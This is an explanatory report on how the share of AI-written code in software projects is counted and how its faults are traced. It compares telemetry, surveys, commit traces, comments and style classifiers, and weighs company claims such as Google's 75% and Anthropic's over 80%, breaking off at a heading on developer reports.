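# Measuring how much production code AI writes and how defective it is

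## What counts as AI-written code, and when has it entered production?

Source code is the text in which programmers write instructions for a computer. Until about 2021, people typed nearly all of it, apart from files that conventional tools generate by fixed rules. AI models now write a growing share, either by finishing a line that a programmer has begun or by carrying out a whole task from a request in plain English. Companies, researchers and governments want to know how much of the code in use comes from these models and whether it has more faults than the rest, but no public body measures either. The available figures come from AI companies, sellers of measuring tools and academics. They often conflict, largely because these groups count different things at different points between a programmer's request and a running program.

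### From prompt to deployment

In an invented example, the staff of an online shop want to look up orders by surname. A developer types a request, the prompt, into a coding agent, an AI system that edits files, runs code and submits changes with little step-by-step direction. The agent proposes some lines, and the developer accepts most of them and deletes a few later. At this stage the only things to count are prompts, sessions, lines proposed and lines accepted, and only the tool's maker and the employer can count them. The number of lines accepted can be much larger than the number kept. Anthropic's customer dashboards for its coding agent, Claude Code, exclude rejected suggestions from "lines accepted" but do not subtract lines that the developer deletes afterwards. *Claude Code activity breakdown*, a help page from Swarmia, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, gives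 the example of an engineer who accepts 200 lines while making a ten-line change.

The developer then saves the work as a commit, a recorded change to the codebase with an author, a date and a message. Anyone with access to the project's history can count commits and the lines each one adds or removes. Everyone has that access for open-source projects, but only the company does for most company software. The developer puts one or more commits into a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can inspect before it joins the project. Automated tests run on it and produce a count of passes and failures. A colleague may review it, and the history usually shows whether anyone did. Then somebody merges it into the project's main version.

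Production code is code that runs in software people actually use. After the search box is merged, it still has to be released and deployed before the shop's staff can use it. A release packages merged changes as a numbered version, and deployment installs that version where it will run. The search box enters production at deployment, or later if the developer has hidden it behind a switch. A web company may deploy within minutes of a merge. Changes to a phone app reach production when users update the app, and changes to a library (code that other programs use) do so only when another project in use adopts the new version.

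Anthropic describes its count of merged lines as code "shipped" with Claude Code's help, but the count doesn't track what happens to code after it is merged. Pull requests merged into any branch, or parallel version of the project, count equally, even if the branch is an experiment that nobody will release. The AI-written share of merged code equals the AI-written share of production code only if AI-written and human-written changes are equally likely to be released and kept.

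### AI-written and AI-involved code

AI-written code is code whose text an AI model produced, regardless of who requested or approved it. AI-involved code is a file or change that mixes AI-written and human-written text. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, but call AI-written code "AI-generated". They searched public projects for comments in which programmers credit an AI tool. If a comment says that ChatGPT generated the function below it, the file is AI-involved but only that function counts as AI-generated. The same credit at the top of a file covers the whole file. They extracted 9,843 whole-file snapshots that were likely AI-generated, along with 42,792 functions and other smaller units, from 19,816 AI-involved files. Counting every line of the original files as AI-written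 would have included a good deal of human-written code.

The way of working matters too. Autocomplete proposes the next few words or lines while a programmer types, and the programmer accepts them with a keystroke and commits them under their own name. A coding agent may write the whole change and submit it. Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* measures autocomplete by the character:

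AI share = accepted AI characters ÷ (accepted AI characters + manually typed characters)

The formula omits pasted characters. It is a sensible record of how people use autocomplete, but it describes keystrokes, and the finished code can look quite different.

Suppose autocomplete supplies a function of 400 characters, and the developer deletes half of it and types 200 new characters. Half of the finished text is AI-written, and the function as a whole is AI-involved. Google's formula divides the 400 characters supplied by the 600 supplied or typed, which gives 67%. Anthropic does not attribute code to its tool once a developer's version differs by more than 20%, so the function could score zero under a rule like that. If a comment above the function credits an AI tool, the method of Mao and colleagues counts the entire function. The same function can therefore be 0%, 50%, 67% or 100% AI,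 depending on the definition.

In the opposite case, an AI model rewrites human code. The new text is AI-written, even if the idea behind it, and perhaps an error in it, came from a person. *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft standard for recording authorship from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, labels code as human, AI, mixed or unknown. "Mixed" covers both human-edited AI output and AI-edited human code. The label records that both contributed but not which one edited the other's work, which anyone assigning responsibility for a fault would want to know.

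A developer may also read a suggestion in a chat window and type it out by hand. The code is AI-written because a model produced the text, but Google's formula would count every character as human. If the developer pasted it instead, the formula would leave it out. Anthropic compares merged lines with Claude Code's output, ignoring differences in spacing, quotation marks and capitalization, so a faithful copy could still match if the tool had also edited that file. Someone looking only at the project's history would probably see nothing unusual. When an agent writes a script that then writes the code, Cursor attributes the code to the agent.

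### Lines, commits, pull requests and projects

The measured share of AI-written code can depend on the unit of counting, even when everyone agrees who wrote each line. For example, a company with four projects might merge ten pull requests in one week, containing 40 commits that add 2,000 lines in total. In the first project, an agent writes one whole pull request, with two commits and 900 lines. In the second, autocomplete supplies 60 lines of one commit, and a person writes the rest of that commit. In the third, autocomplete supplies 20 lines in each of two pull requests, within a single mixed commit in each. The fourth project uses no AI, and people write everything else.

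| Unit | Total | Containing any AI-written line | Entirely AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added lines | 2,000 | 1,000 (50%) | 1,000 (50%) |
| Commits | 40 | 5 (12.5%) | 2 (5%) |
| Pull requests | 10 | 4 (40%) | 1 (10%) |
| Projects | 4 | 3 (75%) | 0 (0%) |

Someone could truthfully report the AI share for this week as either 75% or 5%. The choice of threshold affects the figure as much as the choice of unit. Anthropic counts a merged pull request as AI-assisted if it contains at least one line written with Claude Code, which would give 40% here. Counting lines also requires a rule for which ones to include. Anthropic's count skips blank lines, lines with only brackets, and files that other tools generate automatically.

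The measured share of AI-written code also depends on how a team records its changes. Many teams squash each pull request into a single commit when they merge it. If the company did so, its 40 commits would become ten and the share containing AI-written lines would rise from 12.5% to 40%, with no change in anyone's work. Squashing can also remove the agent's name. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, compared their own count of commits with another group's count of pull requests. OpenAI's Codex had 814,522 pull requests but only 843 identifiable commits, while Claude Code had 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 commits. The gap is too large to be explained by the somewhat different periods the two datasets cover. Khosravani and Mockus attribute it to workflow, since Codex's changes mostly arrive through squashed pull requests.

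Whether a study counts pull requests or direct commits affects what kind of work AI appears to do. Devin, a coding agent that leaves traces in both, added features in 45% of its classified pull requests and fixed bugs in 27%. Among its direct commits, 21% added features and 46% fixed bugs.

### Bugs, vulnerabilities and alerts

An employee at the shop searches for O'Brien and the program crashes. This is a bug, because the software does something its makers did not intend. The code pastes whatever the user types straight into a database command, and the apostrophe ends the name too early. A dishonest employee could type database commands after the apostrophe to read or alter records that are off limits, so the bug is also a vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability, in essence, as a weakness in a product that somebody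 can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Most bugs, such as a misaligned button, are not vulnerabilities because an attacker cannot exploit them.

This type of mistake is SQL injection, number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of weakness types that the non-profit MITRE maintains. A CVE identifier refers to one publicly disclosed vulnerability in particular software. One type of weakness in the CWE can be the root cause of many vulnerabilities with CVE records, according to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

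CVE counts are an incomplete measure of defects in AI-written code. The CVE Program tells the organisations that issue identifiers not to assign them to vulnerabilities in products that were never publicly available. The shop's in-house search could run in production for years with a serious vulnerability that never receives an identifier. Products that share the same vulnerable code also share one identifier, so a flaw in a popular library counts once however many programs contain it.

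Static analysis looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it. Each warning is called an alert, and researchers often report alert density, the number of alerts per thousand lines of code (KLOC). A good tool might have flagged the shop's database line before the merge, but someone still has to check whether an alert points to a real defect. When Mao and colleagues ran CodeQL, a widely used analysis tool, two categories of unused or ineffective code accounted for 44.6% of the alerts in AI-generated code. Only about one alert in twenty was high-risk. A low alert density doesn't prove that code is safe, since a tool finds only the patterns it was built to detect.

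An exploited flaw is a vulnerability that an attacker has used against a real system. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a catalogue of known cases. It is a far closer measure of actual harm than a count of alerts, but it is much smaller and grows more slowly.

### Tracing a fault to the change that caused it

To say that AI caused a bug, someone has to find the change that introduced it. The usual method is blame tracing, also known as SZZ after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who proposed it in 2005. As *SZZ Unleashed* (2019) describes it, researchers link a bug report to the commit that fixed it, list the lines that the fix changed, and use the git blame command to find which earlier commits touched those lines. They then rule out commits that could not have caused the bug.

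The shop's history might contain three commits:

1. A developer writes line 12, which builds the unsafe database command.
2. A coding agent tidies the file and changes the spacing on line 12.
3. Another developer rewrites line 12 to fix the O'Brien crash.

Tracing back from the fix would correctly lead to the first commit if the second didn't exist. Because it does, the basic method stops at the agent's commit and attributes a person's error to an AI system. If the AI system had written the first commit and a person the second, the method would attribute the AI system's error to the person. Later versions of SZZ try to skip cosmetic changes, which would correct the result in this example.

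*Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) tested ten existing methods for finding the commit that introduced a bug, using 79 fixes to Java programs. The correct answers came from *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (2021), which collected fixes whose developers had named that commit themselves. Basic SZZ found 66% of the bug-introducing commits, but only 28% of the commits it flagged had introduced the bug. F1 combines those two rates into one score, where 1 is perfect. Basic SZZ scored 0.39, and Claude Code, with no restrictions on how it searched the history, scored 0.77.

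Claude Code's score rose to 0.94 after Kondo and colleagues corrected or removed doubtful cases. But they checked only the cases where Claude Code disagreed with the recorded answer, which biases the new score upward.

Some of those disagreements have no clear answer. In four cases, one commit introduced a dormant fault and a later commit triggered it by changing how the program used the code. The same test passed just before the later commit and failed just after it. If a person wrote the first commit and an agent wrote the second, who introduced the bug depends on whether "bug" means the flaw or the failure. The fix may also be in a different part of the code from the cause. Kondo and colleagues cite a study of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, in which the commit that introduced the bug and the commit that fixed it changed entirely different files in more than 13%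 of cases. In those cases, tracing the history of the repaired lines would not lead to the commit that introduced the bug.

Large studies sometimes use a cruder method than line-by-line tracing. Khosravani and Mockus treated the last commit to the same file before a fix as the suspect, whatever lines it had changed. On 357 test cases, this method agreed with line-by-line tracing 99% of the time about whether the suspect commit came from AI or a person. That is weak evidence that the method can identify AI commits, because line-by-line tracing attributed only 1.1% of the cases, about four, to AI. A method that always answered "human" would have agreed almost as often.

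Other measures track what people do with a change and don't require knowing who caused a particular bug. Churn is the share of new code that developers rewrite or delete within a set period. GitClear (2024), a seller of code-analysis tools, uses two weeks. Revert rate is the share of changes that someone later undoes as a whole. Review coverage is the share of merged changes that someone other than the author examined before merging. If the developer who wrote the prompt is the only person to read an agent's pull request, the change counts as reviewed only if the agent is considered the author.

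## How can AI-written code be recognised afterwards?

A finished line of code contains no record of who wrote it. The project's history gives only the name on the account that saved each commit. *The Ground Is Shifting* (2026), a critique of software measurement, points out that when a developer accepts a function from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and commits it, the commit looks just like one typed by hand. Anyone counting AI-written code later needs other evidence, which can come from the tools' logs, the developers' own estimates, traces in the project's history, comments that credit an AI tool, or the style of the code.

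### Tool telemetry

Telemetry, the usage data that a tool sends to its maker or to the employer that runs it, is the most direct evidence because the tool logs the text as it produces it. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) note in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* that collecting telemetry requires close control over how people use the tool, which mostly only companies that build their own tools have. Meta, for example, could report that its engineers accepted 22% of the suggestions from its in-house assistant, CodeCompose, and that the assistant wrote 8% of the company's code.

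Each log covers one tool. If a developer at the online shop pastes in a function from a chatbot, the coding agent's log won't include it. One tool may also rewrite code that another produced, so adding up the makers' figures could count some lines twice.

Saved transcripts of agent sessions may give an employer a second source of evidence. In *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a fintech startup, the team's lead had opened pull requests without any AI marker, so the researchers searched the transcripts for the command that had opened each one. They labelled the other engineers' unmarked pull requests "unmarked" rather than "human-written", because those engineers used agents too.

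### Developers' own estimates

Surveys can cover every tool and reach private companies, but they depend on developers' memory and honesty. In a 2023 GitHub survey of 500 US developers, 92% said they used AI coding tools. Khosravani and Mockus object that such answers can't show how many commits AI contributed to, and that people tend to give answers that make them look good. A developer might hide AI use from a sceptical colleague, or exaggerate it to a manager who paid for the licences.

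Developers may also not know how much of their code AI wrote. Robbes and colleagues describe an experiment in which programmers believed that the Cursor editor had cut their working time by 20%, when their working time had increased by 19%. The experiment didn't test whether they could tell how much code AI had written, but it's a reason to be wary of such estimates.

Contributors and maintainers sometimes disagree about how much of a change AI wrote. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. The commits carried no AI marker, so the project's history can't show who was right.

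### Traces in the project's history

An attribution trace is a mark that an AI tool leaves in a project's history. Coding agents leave far more of them than autocomplete does, because an agent often makes the commit or opens the pull request itself. Khosravani and Mockus sort the traces into four types. They labelled 495 matches by hand to find out how reliable each type is, using copies of public projects' histories made in October 2025 and April 2026.

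| Trace | Example | Correct matches, October 2025 | Correct matches, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot account | OpenHands commits under its own name and email address | 100% | 100% |
| Message signature | Replit adds a line about itself to the commit message | 75% | 90.5% |
| Author-name suffix | Aider adds "(aider)" to the developer's name | 78.9% | 86.8% |
| Configuration file | The project contains CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for Claude Code | not checked | 92% |

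Some of these samples are small, with 38 matches behind each of the figures for name suffixes. Some searches by author name may also match people named Claude. For configuration files, "correct" means only that the file really was a configuration file. More importantly, the check measures how often a match is right but not how many AI-written commits leave nothing to match, and nobody knows that number.

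The choice of trace can greatly change a count. Khosravani and Mockus searched World of Code, an archive of more than 180 million code repositories, for commits by Claude Code. Searching for its bot account found 28,154. Adding message signatures, such as a line naming Claude as co-author, brought the total to the 850,157 mentioned earlier. Searching for the bot account alone therefore found only 3.3% of the detected commits. Errors in the signature search can't explain the gap, because the share would still be below 5% if a quarter of the signature matches were wrong, as in the October 2025 sample. In the April 2026 data, the bot account search found 4% of the detected commits.

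The factor of thirty applies to Claude Code, which usually appears as a co-author on a developer's own commit. It does not apply to every tool's bot-account count, since Devin, for instance, routinely commits under a bot account. The count of 850,157 is a minimum, because it excludes commits whose marker someone removed or switched off.

Markers are easy to switch off. According to Horikawa and colleagues, Claude Code's users can replace its credit line with any text they like, and Cursor's users and administrators can disable theirs. Microsoft changed Visual Studio Code's default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases. A sudden rise or fall in marked commits may therefore reflect a new default rather than a change in how people work.

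Commit markers can undercount AI-written code even when a team wants to track it. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) includes an audit of one project's 2,778 commits, which found an explicit agent marker on 788 (28.4%). Early in the project, agents running on team members' computers had committed under those people's names without a marker. The true share must therefore be higher than 28.4%, but the commit history doesn't show by how much.

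Configuration files show that somebody set up a tool, which is weaker evidence than a commit. Of 21,078 projects with a Claude configuration file, 63.6% also had at least one commit with a Claude marker. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar proportion, 71.6%, across 4,738 projects and five tools. The remaining projects may have used AI without leaving a marker, or never used it. *Agentic Much?* (2026), by the same group as Robbes and colleagues' paper, found agent commits but no configuration files in 12,951 of 128,018 projects. In another 2,606, the only sign of an agent in the project's files was an instruction to keep the agent's files out of the shared history.

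A marker on a pull request doesn't mean that an agent wrote all of it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that agents wrote an average of 78.8% of the commits in merged agent pull requests, and every commit in only 54.1% of those pull requests.

### How squash merges erase traces

Suppose Codex builds the shop's surname search on a branch called "codex/surname-search", makes two commits and opens a pull request. The pull request's page on GitHub shows the branch name, any labels and both commits. If the team squashes the two commits into one when merging, the combined commit often has a person as its author and a new message. A researcher who downloads the main version's history gets only that combined commit. The pull request's page still shows that Codex was involved, but a search of commits won't find this evidence.

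Claude Code, by contrast, tends to commit directly, with its credit line in the commit message. Studies that collect pull requests miss these commits unless someone opens a pull request for them.

This is why the earlier counts of pull requests and commits were lopsided for Codex and Claude Code. The two methods also find largely different projects. AIDev, the dataset behind those pull-request counts, lists 84,704 repositories where Codex was active, and Khosravani and Mockus's commit search found 37 of them. When they compared the two methods for Claude Code over the same months, December 2024 to July 2025, pull requests missed 79% of the repositories found through commits. Robbes and colleagues saw the same pattern when they searched GitHub directly in October 2025. Codex's branch name appeared about 2.1 million times, but its email address appeared on only 305 commits. Claude Code had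 about 20,700 branches and 2.7 million commits.

Codex accounts for 87% of the pull requests in AIDev, so a study that uses the whole dataset is largely a study of Codex, even if its title refers to AI agents in general. Studies of commits, however, provide almost no information about Codex.

### Comments that credit an AI tool

Comments like those Mao and colleagues searched for are a form of "self-admitted" AI use, a term from *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025), which collected 1,292 such mentions. Unlike a commit marker, a comment is part of the file, so it survives a squash merge. It can also identify the function that the tool wrote, whereas a commit marker covers the whole commit.

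But few people write these comments. Galster and colleagues describe self-admission as a precise signal that is bound to be incomplete, since many projects don't disclose their AI use. The missing cases are unlikely to be random. Someone who asks a chatbot for a whole function has more reason to note where it came from than someone who accepts half a line from autocomplete twenty times an hour. A search will also count code as ChatGPT's if a colleague has since rewritten it but left the comment in place. Researchers can use these files as a sample of AI-written code, but can't use them to work out how much AI-written code there is.

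### Classifiers trained on code style

Only a classifier can look for AI-written code that carries no marker. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, built one for Python functions. They took functions that people had written in 2018, before capable AI models existed, and added some from later collections of human-written code. One AI model described each function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description, which produced pairs of functions that do the same job. They then trained a neural network to tell the human-written and AI-written functions apart. On functions it hadn't seen, it had an AUC of about 0.96, which means it would rank a random AI-written function as more likely to be AI-written than a random human-written one about 96% of the time. Guesswork would score 0.5.

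The share of code that a classifier flags is not the share that AI wrote. It includes some human-written code and leaves out some AI-written code:

flagged share = detection rate × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

The detection rate is the proportion of AI-written code that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the proportion of human-written code that it flags by mistake. Rearranging the equation gives the correction that Daniotti and colleagues use:

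true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a classifier flags 30% of functions as AI-written and has a detection rate of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of the functions that AI wrote. If its false-positive rate, the share of human-written functions it wrongly flags, is 10%, the true AI-written share is (30 − 10) ÷ (80 − 10), or 28.6%. If the false-positive rate is 20%, the true share is (30 − 20) ÷ (80 − 20), or 16.7%. At 30% it would be zero, because false positives alone could account for every flag. With a false-positive rate of 10% and a detection rate of 50%, the true share would be half.

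The correction is only as accurate as those two rates, which researchers have to measure on code they already know was written by a person or by an AI. Daniotti and colleagues' AI-written examples came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini. Those models were a reasonable choice for a study of code up to the end of 2024. Researchers applying the same classifier to code from 2026 would have to measure its detection rate again on code from current models.

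### A detector that flagged 82% of a project in 2021

*An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (July 2026) shows what can happen without that step. Ji, Wang and colleagues ran an existing detector, DetectCodeGPT, on copies of eight active open-source projects taken every October from 2021 to 2025. The share of code flagged as probably AI-written fell in half of the projects, even though AI coding tools went from a novelty to everyday use over those years. It fell from 57% to 38% in Guava, a Google library, and from 41% to 26% in Kafka, a data-processing system. Only one project, Act, showed a clear increase, from 11% to 22%.

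In October 2021, the detector flagged 82% of the code in go-github, another Google library, as AI-written. GitHub had released the first preview of Copilot less than four months earlier, so nearly all of those flags must have been false positives. Ji and colleagues say that the early figures aren't evidence of AI use. Much of the flagged code consisted of tests, which are often repetitive and full of fixed data, and they suspect that the detector mistakes this regularity for a machine's style. The detector is also sensitive to its threshold. When they loosened the threshold by 20%, the detector flagged more than 90% of the code in every project.

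They argue that the trend can still be informative if the 2021 figure serves as a baseline, but the correction formula gives reason to doubt this. If go-github contained no AI-written code in 2021, the false-positive rate was 82%. By 2025 the flagged share had dropped to 70%. For any detection rate above 82%, the formula gives a negative share of AI-written code, which is impossible. So either the human-written code had changed and set off fewer false alarms, or the detector flags AI-written code less often than it flags this project's human-written code. In the second case, adding AI-written code would lower the flagged share. If the detector caught half of all AI-written code, for example, the drop from 82% to 70% would mean that AI had written 39% of the project by 2025.

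Ji and colleagues suggest that the decline may have occurred because developers became more selective about using AI or because newer models write code that looks more human. Separate evidence indicates that DetectCodeGPT can't recognise code from newer models. In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested it on files by Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and other recent models. Its average AUC was 0.518, barely better than guessing. With the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written files, it caught 0.4% of the files containing AI-written code, whereas flagging files at random would have caught 1%. The falling curves in the July study therefore can't show whether these projects contain more or less AI-written code than they used to.

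Newer detectors do better on some tasks. Xu and colleagues trained their own on output from 2026 models, and at the same 1% setting it caught 48% of the files. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of 19,445 files from projects created before 2022. It did well when a model had written the whole file, but it was only modestly better than labelling every file human when a model had filled gaps inside human-written code. Those fragments are short, and they copy the naming and layout of the code around them. When Xu and colleagues removed comments from one version of the detector's input, its detection rate fell from 47% to 21%.

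### A useful total from unreliable flags

Horikawa and colleagues tried to identify individual commits made by agents. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects, used markers to label the agents' work, and then hid the markers from their classifiers. The best classifier reached an AUC of 0.859. However, agents had made only 5.9% of the recent commits, and at that share, at most a third of the commits it flagged were made by agents.

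When AI-written commits are rare, most of the commits a classifier flags can be human-written. Suppose agents wrote 59 of 1,000 commits, and the classifier has the 80% detection rate and 10% false-positive rate from the earlier example. It flags 47 of the agents' commits and 94 of the people's, so two out of three flags are wrong. The correction formula still recovers the right total, converting the 14.1% flagged to 5.9%. A classifier can thus estimate the AI share of a large body of code while being useless as evidence about any one commit. However, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed false-positive rate. A researcher who believed the rate was 12% would get an AI share of about 3%.

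The real classifier may be somewhat better than it looks, because some of its apparent mistakes could be agent commits without markers. But it relied less on the code than on the length of the commit message and the size of the change. Claude Code's messages typically had 73 words, against 10 for people's. With only the code as input, the AUC was 0.716. The classifiers also got worse quickly. For Copilot, the AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months, as fewer of its commits carried the standard message it had used for squash merges.

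### Which method suits which question

A company that wants to know how much a particular tool contributes should match that tool's telemetry against merged code. Surveys are better for asking why developers use AI and what they do with it, especially in companies that won't share their code.

To study faults, researchers need specific pieces of code that AI almost certainly wrote. They can find these through traces and comments, provided that they search both commits and pull requests and check a sample by hand. Finding human-written code for comparison is harder, because unmarked code may also be AI-written. If AI wrote 20% of the unmarked code, and that code were as faulty as the marked code, the measured difference between the two groups would be only 80% of the real difference between AI-written and human-written code. Using code from before 2021 avoids this problem but introduces another,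 because people's habits have also changed since then.

Of the five methods, only a classifier with corrected errors can estimate the total share of AI-written code, including autocomplete, in public projects. Traces provide a minimum. Trends are the hardest to measure, because vendors change their markers and new models change the style of the code. A researcher comparing two years has to measure the classifier's error rates separately for each.

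## How much new code is AI-written?

Published estimates of the AI share of new code run from under 2% to over 90%. The highest come from companies that develop AI models. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in October 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. In May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, estimated the share at about 50% for October 2025. Microsoft's figure was about a third in spring 2025, according to TechRadar (2026). Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, said in 2026 that AI generates 65% of its new code.

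Surveys of developers give lower figures. DX, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, asks developers at its client companies every quarter how much of their merged code AI wrote. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026) reports an average of 27.4% for early 2026, and its *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) reports 52.7% for the next quarter. Sonar, which sells code-analysis tools, surveyed developers online in October 2025 for its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Sonar's respondents put the share at 42%. In mid-2026, developers told JetBrains, which makes code editors, that agents wrote about 47% of their code unaided, according to JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026).

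Researchers can check public code themselves, but they count different things in it. The most recent figures come from *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), by the research firm Amplifying. The report draws on the firm's Coding Agents Index, a daily count of the marks that agents leave on GitHub.

| Population | Period | AI share | What the share counts | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2024; autumn 2025; April 2026 | 25%; 50%; 75% | New code, unit not given | Company statements, from The Decoder |
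| Microsoft | Spring 2025 | About 33% | New code, unit not given | Press report, from TechRadar |
| Snap | 2026 | 65% | New code, unit not given | Company statement |
| Anthropic | October 2025 | About 50% | Merged lines | Outside estimate by Redwood Research |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines merged to production | Internal attribution by Anthropic |
| Developers at DX's clients | Late 2025; early 2026; spring 2026 | 22%; 27.4%; 52.7% | Merged code without major human rewrites | Developers' estimates, from DX and its earlier releases |
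| Developers and their managers | October 2025 | 42% | Code that AI "generated or significantly assisted" | Survey of 1,149 people by Sonar |
| Professional developers worldwide | May to July 2026 | 47% | Last month's code, written entirely by agents | Survey of over 15,000 people by JetBrains |
| US developers on GitHub | End of 2024 | 29% | Python functions | Classifier, by Daniotti and colleagues |
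| 128,018 GitHub projects | February 2026 | 22.2% to 28.7% | Projects with any sign of an agent | Traces, from *Agentic Much?* |
| Public projects with agent traces | 2025 to 2026 | 1.6% to 6.7% | Activity, excluding ordinary bots | Traces, by Khosravani and Mockus |
| Public GitHub pull requests | Late November 2026 | 17.8% | Pull requests with an agent's mark | Sample of 1,990 by Amplifying |
| The same, in 32 languages | October 2026 | 30.1% | Pull requests with an agent's mark | Traces, by Amplifying |

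Much of the spread is due to the figures' different dates. Most of the figures above 50% are from spring 2026 or later, and no figure from before 2026 exceeds 50%. The remaining differences depend on what each organisation counted and whom it asked.

### What the companies count

Pichai did not give a unit for his percentages. The character-based formula that Google Research published for autocomplete would suit the 25% of October 2024. By April 2026, Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports, Pichai was describing engineers who supervise teams of agents. An engineer who hands a task to an agent types almost none of the resulting code, so under the old formula nearly 100% of the change would count as AI-written. If Google has changed its unit since 2024, that could explain part of the rise. It is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because the share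 went up at every announcement, including one of about 30% in April 2025 (Kanchwala, *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, 2026).

Microsoft's figure of "about a third" is more than a year and a half old. Google's share more than doubled in the twelve months after spring 2025, so Microsoft's figure is probably a poor estimate of its current share.

Meta's figure is a target for the share of its engineers who use AI heavily. Semafor describes the company as aiming for levels similar to Google's by the middle of 2026. The trade press reports the target as 65% of engineers using AI for more than 75% of the code they commit. If all engineers commit equal amounts of code and the other 35% use no AI, Meta could hit this target with AI involved in only about 49% of its code (0.65 × 0.75). If the other engineers used AI for half of their code, the company-wide share would be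 about 66%. Both shares are below Google's 75%, and "use AI for" could easily include code that a person typed with some help from AI.

Anthropic gives the clearest definition of any company. In a footnote, it defines its figure as the share of lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. It also gives two reasons to think the true share is higher. The attribution system misses some of Claude's work, and the lines not attributed to Claude aren't all human work, since they include files that conventional tools generate automatically.

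The second reason can matter a lot. Suppose 10% of merged lines are auto-generated and Claude wrote 80% of the total. Then Claude wrote 80 of every 90 lines written by either Claude or a person, which is 89%. Anthropic's customer dashboards leave out auto-generated files, so a customer whose engineers worked exactly as Anthropic's do would see a higher percentage than Anthropic reports for itself.

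Claude's share of Anthropic's code rose from the low single digits in 2024 to over 80%, mainly because Anthropic added a great deal of AI-written code, and much less because people stopped writing their own. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. A fifth of that is 1.6 times the 2024 amount, so the code not attributed to Claude seems to have grown by about 60% per engineer, although some of it is auto-generated and some was probably written by Claude.

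### The dispute over Anthropic's 90%

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Seven months later he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that within Anthropic this was "absolutely true". When Benioff asked whether the model really wrote 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it did on many teams, but not uniformly. Several news articles left out this qualification. A month before that interview, Amodei had given the share as "70, 80, 90%".

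Redwood Research concluded that the prediction had not come true, even if it applied only to Anthropic. It relied on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees, and had no access to the company's logs. It estimated that AI wrote about 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams and roughly 50% across the company. If the count included all useful code, such as single-use scripts, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

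Both numbers can thus describe the same company if they cover different teams or different code. If AI writes 90% of the merged lines on two of ten equally productive teams and 40% on the other eight, the company average is 50%. Or suppose a company merges 1,000 lines, of which AI wrote 500, and its engineers also have AI write 4,000 lines of throwaway scripts. AI then wrote 50% of the merged code and 90% of all the code (4,500 of 5,000 lines).

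The 50% was the relevant figure for faults in production code, because a script that plots one experiment's results and is then deleted can't cause an outage for customers a year later. The wider count still matters, because throwaway scripts can delete data or leak a password while they run, and an AI company's experiments depend on them. However, Amodei didn't say which count he was using. Redwood asked Anthropic to publish the number in a more formal document, with an exact account of the method.

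According to the 2026 footnote, the "90% or more" in the leadership's public estimates includes scripts and experimental code, while the "over 80%" covers only merged lines. Redwood had drawn the same distinction. Anthropic's published figure for merged lines had therefore not clearly reached 90% by May 2026, fourteen months after the prediction, though it may have if auto-generated lines are excluded. Redwood had guessed that a reasonable version of the prediction would come true after nine to fifteen months.

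Redwood also doubted that one can infer much about productivity from the percentage, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code, which raises the AI share. A thousand lines of an internal page that nobody opens count a hundred times as much as ten lines that fix a billing error. Anthropic accepts a version of this point. It calls lines of code an imperfect measure and says that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the real gain.

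Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all sell AI coding tools, so reporting a high share of AI-written code is good advertising for them. Their numbers may still be accurate, and only they have the logs. Given this incentive, a figure with a published definition, such as Anthropic's 80%, deserves more weight than a remark in an interview.

### What developers report

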